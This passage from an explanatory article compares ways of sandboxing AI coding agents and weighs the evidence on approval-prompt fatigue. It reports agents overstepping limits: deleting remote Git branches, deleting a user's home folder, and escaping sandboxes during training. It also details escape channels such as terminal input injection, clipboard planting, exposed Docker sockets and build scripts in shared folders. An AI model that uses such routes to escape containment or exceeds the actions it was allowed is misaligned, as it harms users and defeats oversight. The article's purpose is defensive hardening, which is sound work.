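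Developers can review an agent's code before running it, but they may become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift may be justified, because the code may have improved or the reviewers may have learned which changes needed attention. The figures also come from code review, where people expect to read carefully, so they are weak evidence of how closely a developer looks at a script before running it.

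### Do approval prompts work?

The best argument for approval prompts is that a person can recognise a mistake that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git server. A sandbox that lets Git contact the server cannot distinguish the branches the user wanted to keep from the others, but the user can if prompted before the deletion.

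Replacing the person with a classifier does not remove the risk. In March 2026, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action. The classifier missed 17%, usually because it identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. Anthropic warned that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

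Removing every check is worse. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or automatic review, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder.

The argument against permission prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex, though a plan may give them more to object to.

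Anthropic's August study measured attention to permission prompts more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

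This is the strongest available evidence of approval fatigue, but it probably doesn't give the failure rate for developers at work. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't using their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

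Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. An agent program therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision for them in future.

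Anthropic reported that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users caught or missed. *Approve What, Exactly?* modelled the effect of fatigue and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. The model's fatigue rates were assumed, so the result supports choosing prompts carefully but doesn't establish how many prompts a person can handle.

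A request to leave the sandbox is a good candidate for one of those remaining prompts, since approving it removes the limits that made the other prompts unnecessary. The approval should cover only what the user was shown. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that restricted each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary. Participants could still avoid repeated prompts, but one impatient click no longer allowed every use of the tool, as it did in the ordinary version.

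## What each kind of isolation closes and leaves open

A developer can draw a boundary around the agent's shell commands, the whole agent program, or a container, virtual machine or remote computer in which the agent runs. A wider boundary separates more from the host, but it also cuts the agent off from things it needs. Developers then add connections to restore access, and the agent can escape through some of them.

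Suppose a developer has a project open in an editor on a Linux laptop, with Docker running and an ssh-agent holding the key to the company's Git server. The developer asks the coding agent to start the test database in Docker, fix a bug, run the tests and push the result over SSH. Without a sandbox, the coding agent can do all of this with no extra setup, but each kind of isolation below interferes with at least one step.

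### Five arrangements and six channels

In this table, "closed" means the boundary blocks the channel unless somebody forwards a connection across it. "Depends" means ordinary setups differ in whether they block it. The first four arrangements share the project folder with the laptop. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few simulated devices, so it starts quickly.

| Channel | Per-command sandbox | Sandbox around the whole agent | Container | MicroVM | Remote machine | What it depends on |
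|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal input | Depends | Depends | Depends | Closed | Closed | The kernel's TIOCSTI setting, and whether the program has its own session or pseudo-terminal |
| Terminal output | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Only filtering by the agent program narrows it |
| Clipboard | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Access to the display, clipboard sharing, and the terminal's OSC 52 setting |
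| Editor bridge | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Access to the laptop's localhost, forwarded ports, and where the editor's extensions run |
| Project files | Open | Open | Open | Open | Depends | How the changes get back to the laptop |
| Sockets | Depends | Depends | Depends | Closed | Closed | Socket filtering, and which sockets or folders the user exposes |

A separate kernel closes the terminal-input route because a program can use TIOCSTI to inject input only into terminals that belong to the kernel it runs on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for macOS in which the agent has its own pseudo-terminal and exchanges data with the Mac over a virtual socket. The same reasoning applies to a remote machine, although published tests of agents there are lacking. A container shares the laptop's kernel, so whether the route is closed depends on which terminal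 the container gets.

The first two columns are identical because the terminal window, the editor and the daemons stay outside both sandboxes.

### Sandboxes that share the laptop's kernel

The agent program runs outside Claude Code's per-command sandbox, so it can still use the editor bridge. Docker does not work in the sandbox, so the developer has to exempt the command that starts the database. The tests need an exemption too, because on Linux a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a database running on the laptop. The push works on Linux if the developer has allowed the Git server and Git can read the key as a file, but the sandbox may block ssh-agent, which is a safer way to handle the key.

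In return, the developer gets a sandbox that is easy to set up and hardly slows anything down. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured their own tool, which combines Landlock and seccomp. It added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. Starting the same command in a new Docker container took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long. In a database benchmark, their sandbox matched the unsandboxed speed, while Docker reached about 76% of it.

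These figures come from one workstation and from the tool's own developers, and they do not cover bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses. The startup gap matters only if every command gets a new container, since an agent that spends the whole session in one container starts it only once. An agent can run dozens of commands a minute, so an extra quarter of a second for each would be noticeable.

Sandlock is slower when it has to check each network message in a separate process. The check increased the time for a short round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model call.

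Putting the whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime takes slightly more work, because the user has to list what the agent may write and contact. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so the list leaves out anything the session creates later, such as a newly cloned repository. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the rule at each write, so it covers new files too. Anthropic advises users to review the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux, everything the session created.

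### Containers

A container gives the agent its own file system, process list and network settings. The agent sees the tools in the container's image and the folders the developer has mounted. The example laptop's ssh-agent and Docker socket are absent from the container unless the developer mounts them. This is a better starting point than a sandbox that exposes the laptop's disk and then blocks parts of it.

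An agent in a container can't start a database in another container unless it has access to Docker. Mounting Docker's socket would provide that access, but it would also give the agent control of the laptop's Docker daemon. Running a second daemon inside the agent's container usually requires privileged mode, which removes much of the container's isolation. If the agent doesn't need to rebuild or restart the database, the developer can instead start it before the session and connect the two containers over a network.

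A dev container managed by an editor such as VS Code can narrow the project-files channel. Most extensions that analyse code then run in the container with the agent, so if a project file causes one of them to start a program, that program runs in the container too. This helps only while the developer works through the container, because a build or Git command run on the laptop itself reads the same files with the laptop's permissions.

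Anthropic rates the setup effort as medium and offers an example dev container with a firewall that blocks connections by default. Developers can also run the per-command sandbox inside it, but bubblewrap cannot create its usual private view of running processes in an unprivileged container. Anthropic says the setting that works around this considerably weakens the sandbox, so it is suitable only if the container already provides enough isolation.

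### Docker's case for microVMs

Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) argues that containers suit code that somebody has written and reviewed, whereas an agent installs packages and runs commands that nobody specified in advance. Agents also often need a Docker daemon, and Docker doesn't think an ordinary container can isolate one safely. The company's product, Docker Sandboxes, therefore gives each agent a microVM, where it has a private daemon and full administrative rights.

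This solves the example's hardest step, starting the database, because the agent uses its own daemon, which has no access to the laptop's containers. Pushing over SSH takes more work because the developer has to allow the server's address and port, and the laptop's ssh-agent runs outside the microVM. HTTPS may be easier, since a proxy on the laptop can add login details to outgoing requests without storing them there.

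Docker has a commercial interest in this argument. Its sandbox tool is free, but according to the post, Docker is positioning it to become the standard way to run coding agents. The argument about the daemon is still sound, and a microVM would have prevented the escape through Docker Desktop that Lisichkin reported. The published flaws give less support to the broader claim that agents have outgrown containers. Most of them involved a file or a daemon, not a fault in the shared kernel, and a separate kernel doesn't protect against a task file in a shared folder.

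The post's performance evidence is thin. One build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM, a difference the post attributes to noise. But the test ran on a Mac, where Docker already runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine, so the comparison shows little about how much virtualisation would slow a build on a Linux laptop.

Other sources agree that microVMs use more resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's system for training agents, rates their overhead higher than that of containers. DeepSeek uses containers for most software-engineering tasks and microVMs for security work and for agents that operate a computer's screen. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier studies, also finds that containers generally start faster and need less memory than virtual machines. The difference matters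 more to a company that starts thousands of agents than to a developer who runs one for an afternoon.

Other inconveniences are smaller. Docker's microVMs do not share downloaded images, so each new sandbox has to fetch the database image again. Docker also does not carry the user's personal agent settings into the sandbox. In the build test, a library that expected a different memory page size made a successful build look like a failure, and finding the cause took half an hour.

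### How convenience reopens the channels

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, before building SideKernel. Of the 33 who had used a sandbox, eight reported trouble with ports, localhost or networking, eight disliked setting everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. The networking and file-sharing complaints concern connections that a strict sandbox is supposed to cut. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university, and treats the results as anecdotal.

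SideKernel restores many of the connections to the host that isolation closes. It mounts the current folder automatically, shares the clipboard, and makes any port the agent opens available on the Mac. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use the ports to expose a harmful service to the host. The paper lists no risk for the shared clipboard, although an agent could plant a command there for the user to paste into a terminal.

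Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM tools on 23 features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Only SideKernel had built-in clipboard sharing, but the clipboard may still be open in the other four, because the comparison counted only documented features and a terminal may accept OSC 52. Prasakis developed SideKernel and also ran the tests. The score measures convenience, so a higher score can mean more open channels.

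None of the five tools notified the microVM when a file in the shared folder changed on the Mac. A program in the microVM that watches for edits, such as a test runner, may therefore miss changes the developer makes in the editor.

### The shared folder under a virtual machine

The largest remaining gap, which Docker acknowledges in its post, is the project folder. Docker Sandboxes shares it at the same path on both sides, so an edit in the microVM immediately changes the file on the laptop. Besides hooks, task files and build scripts, the folder can contain instructions for a company's automated build servers, so an edit may also affect machines other than the laptop.

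On the example laptop, the agent might change a build script from inside the microVM. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, correctly contains every process the agent starts. But when the laptop's editor analyses the project or the developer builds it, the script runs outside the microVM with the developer's permissions. A stronger hypervisor wouldn't prevent this, because the script is shared with the laptop by design.

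Docker recommends treating an agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger. Its tool can put the agent's work on a separate Git branch for review before merging. But Git diffs do not include hooks, so the developer has to inspect those separately.

A sandbox can also hold back an agent's writes. Sandlock can record them without changing the real files, then commit or discard them when the command ends. The changes would not appear in the editor until the developer accepted them. However, the developer can't watch the edits live and has to review them in one batch. If the developer accepts the batch without reading it, any harmful changes still reach the editor.

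*Tracekit Box* (2026) takes a similar approach to the whole boundary. It uses Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, partly because Firecracker's virtual socket lets the host choose which channels to offer the agent. The agent receives placeholders instead of real credentials, and a proxy adds the real values only for approved servers. The developer still has to decide which changes to accept.

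### A remote machine

If the agent runs on a remote machine, it cannot reach the laptop's disk, Docker daemon or ssh-agent by default. The database has to run on the remote machine or somewhere that machine can connect to. To allow the push, the developer can give the remote machine a key limited to one repository. Forwarding the laptop's ssh-agent is quicker to set up, but it lets the remote machine use every key the ssh-agent holds.

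The developer can close part of the project-files channel by bringing the finished work back through Git, which does not transfer hooks or a repository's local settings. Git still transfers task files, build scripts and source code, so opening or building the project on the laptop can run something the agent wrote. Live synchronisation of the folder would bring back the same problem as under a microVM.

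When the agent runs on a remote machine, the laptop's terminal still displays its output and may accept clipboard requests from it. Microsoft warns that a compromised server can also use an editor's remote connection to run code on the laptop. A developer who wants strong separation should review the changes in a browser or fetch them through Git, without connecting the editor.

Hosted services remove most of the setup. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that the company manages. One proxy limits network access, and another keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. The sessions require a subscription and, for most work on GitHub, a connected account. According to *Tide* (2026), people also use hosted agents to run many tasks for hours without keeping a laptop online. However, users have less control over the environment, and projects that depend on local services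 are harder to reproduce.

### Allow by default and deny by default

Every arrangement also needs a rule for things its policy does not mention. An allow-by-default policy permits them, and a deny-by-default policy refuses them.

Antigravity's macOS profile is the documented example of allowing operations by default and listing the forbidden ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a list will always be incomplete. This criticism is fair, because macOS keeps gaining services and ways to launch programs, and an agent can try many of them.

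OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, keeps file access restricted and displays a warning if a permission profile has no file rules. If network access goes through its proxy and the profile allows no domains, the proxy refuses every domain. Omitting a needed file rule or domain therefore causes a command to fail, which the user will notice.

Sandlock's restrictions reduce compatibility. Common tools such as Python, Node and make ran unmodified, but only after Wang and Zheng granted access to the temporary folders each one needed. Users who run into many such failures may grant far more access than the tool requires.

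Most products mix the two approaches. Claude Code's sandbox denies most writes and network access by default but allows most reads. Within the workspace, it allows writes to everything except a list of protected paths, so that list has the same weakness as Antigravity's list of forbidden operations.

Denying by default also does not protect against a permission that is too broad. Lisichkin, for example, reached Docker Desktop from three deny-by-default sandboxes through the network access they allowed.

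### When the sandbox itself fails

In most of the cases in earlier sections, the sandbox enforced its policy, and a program outside did the damage. A sandbox can also fail to enforce its policy because of a flaw in the kernel, the hypervisor or the vendor's own code. CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549 are failures of this kind in Cursor's own sandbox. An update can fix such a flaw but does not close a shared folder.

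Stronger isolation mainly defends against this second kind of failure. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products in their default configurations on one Linux server. Three used microVMs and one, Daytona, used containers. The fifth, gVisor, runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program between the sandboxed code and the real kernel.

| Product | Type | Host details exposed, out of 28 checks | Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 |
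|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 |

On the first measure, Daytona's container exposed details such as the host's kernel version and disk serial numbers, while the microVMs exposed almost nothing. The second measure doesn't separate the types clearly, because one microVM product had more risky features within reach than the container did.

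Neither column measures overall security. A reachable feature may not be exploitable, and in a microVM it may belong to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploited it would still have to escape the virtual machine. Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default seccomp filter, so its results may be worse than those of an ordinary container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into a ranking.

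Their finding about updates may matter more to someone choosing a product. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually released fixes as soon as a flaw became public, but the sandbox products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to catch up. A microVM with a year-old hypervisor may be a worse choice than a container on a laptop that installs kernel updates promptly.

Some researchers now design systems for the case where an agent breaks out of its virtual machine's limits. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of several agents escaping different sandboxes during training. Its system puts the agent in one virtual machine and the program that checks the agent's file and network requests in another. The processor's hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host, so even an agent that controls its own kernel cannot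 change the policy or erase the log.

In tests on a development board, file-system performance and the delay on short network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. These are early estimates because the board only approximates the hardware the design is meant for. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to detect harmful intent in an action that the policy permits, and a harmful build script written to an approved folder would pass.

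### What the products do by default

These protections help only when they are on, and the four products below differ in whether they are. Some of the products' documentation is harder to date than the rest.

| Product | Default | Main limits on sandboxed commands | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed | On | No writes outside the project or to .git, and no network access | Since version 1.14, August 2026 |
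| Claude Code | Off | Once on: writes to the workspace and a temporary folder, and network access only to approved domains | Documentation covering version 2.1.285 |
| Codex | On in the default permission mode | Writes to the workspace and temporary folders, and no network access | Undated documentation |
| Cursor | Auto-review, which sandboxes shell commands when it can | Writes to the workspace and temporary folders except protected paths, and no network access | Default mode recorded on 23 June 2026 |

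On Windows, Zed's sandbox works only with a WSL shell. Codex has a separate "full access" option that removes the limits on both files and the network.

*Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded Auto-review as the default mode in June. According to Tech Dev Notes' copy of the documentation, Cursor in this mode runs calls it considers safe, sandboxes shell commands where possible and sends anything else to a classifier. The documentation describes the allowlist and classifier as best-effort guardrails. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Git's settings and hooks and the VS Code settings folder among the protected paths. By default, the agent can read files outside the workspace without asking.

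Defaults matter because many developers never consider using a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, 35 of the 68 people who used coding agents had never used one, and most of those who weren't using one said they had never thought about it. Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, was by far the most common agent in the sample. Some of the 26 Codex users may have been working in a sandbox without knowing it, so the survey probably measures awareness of sandboxes better than protection by them.
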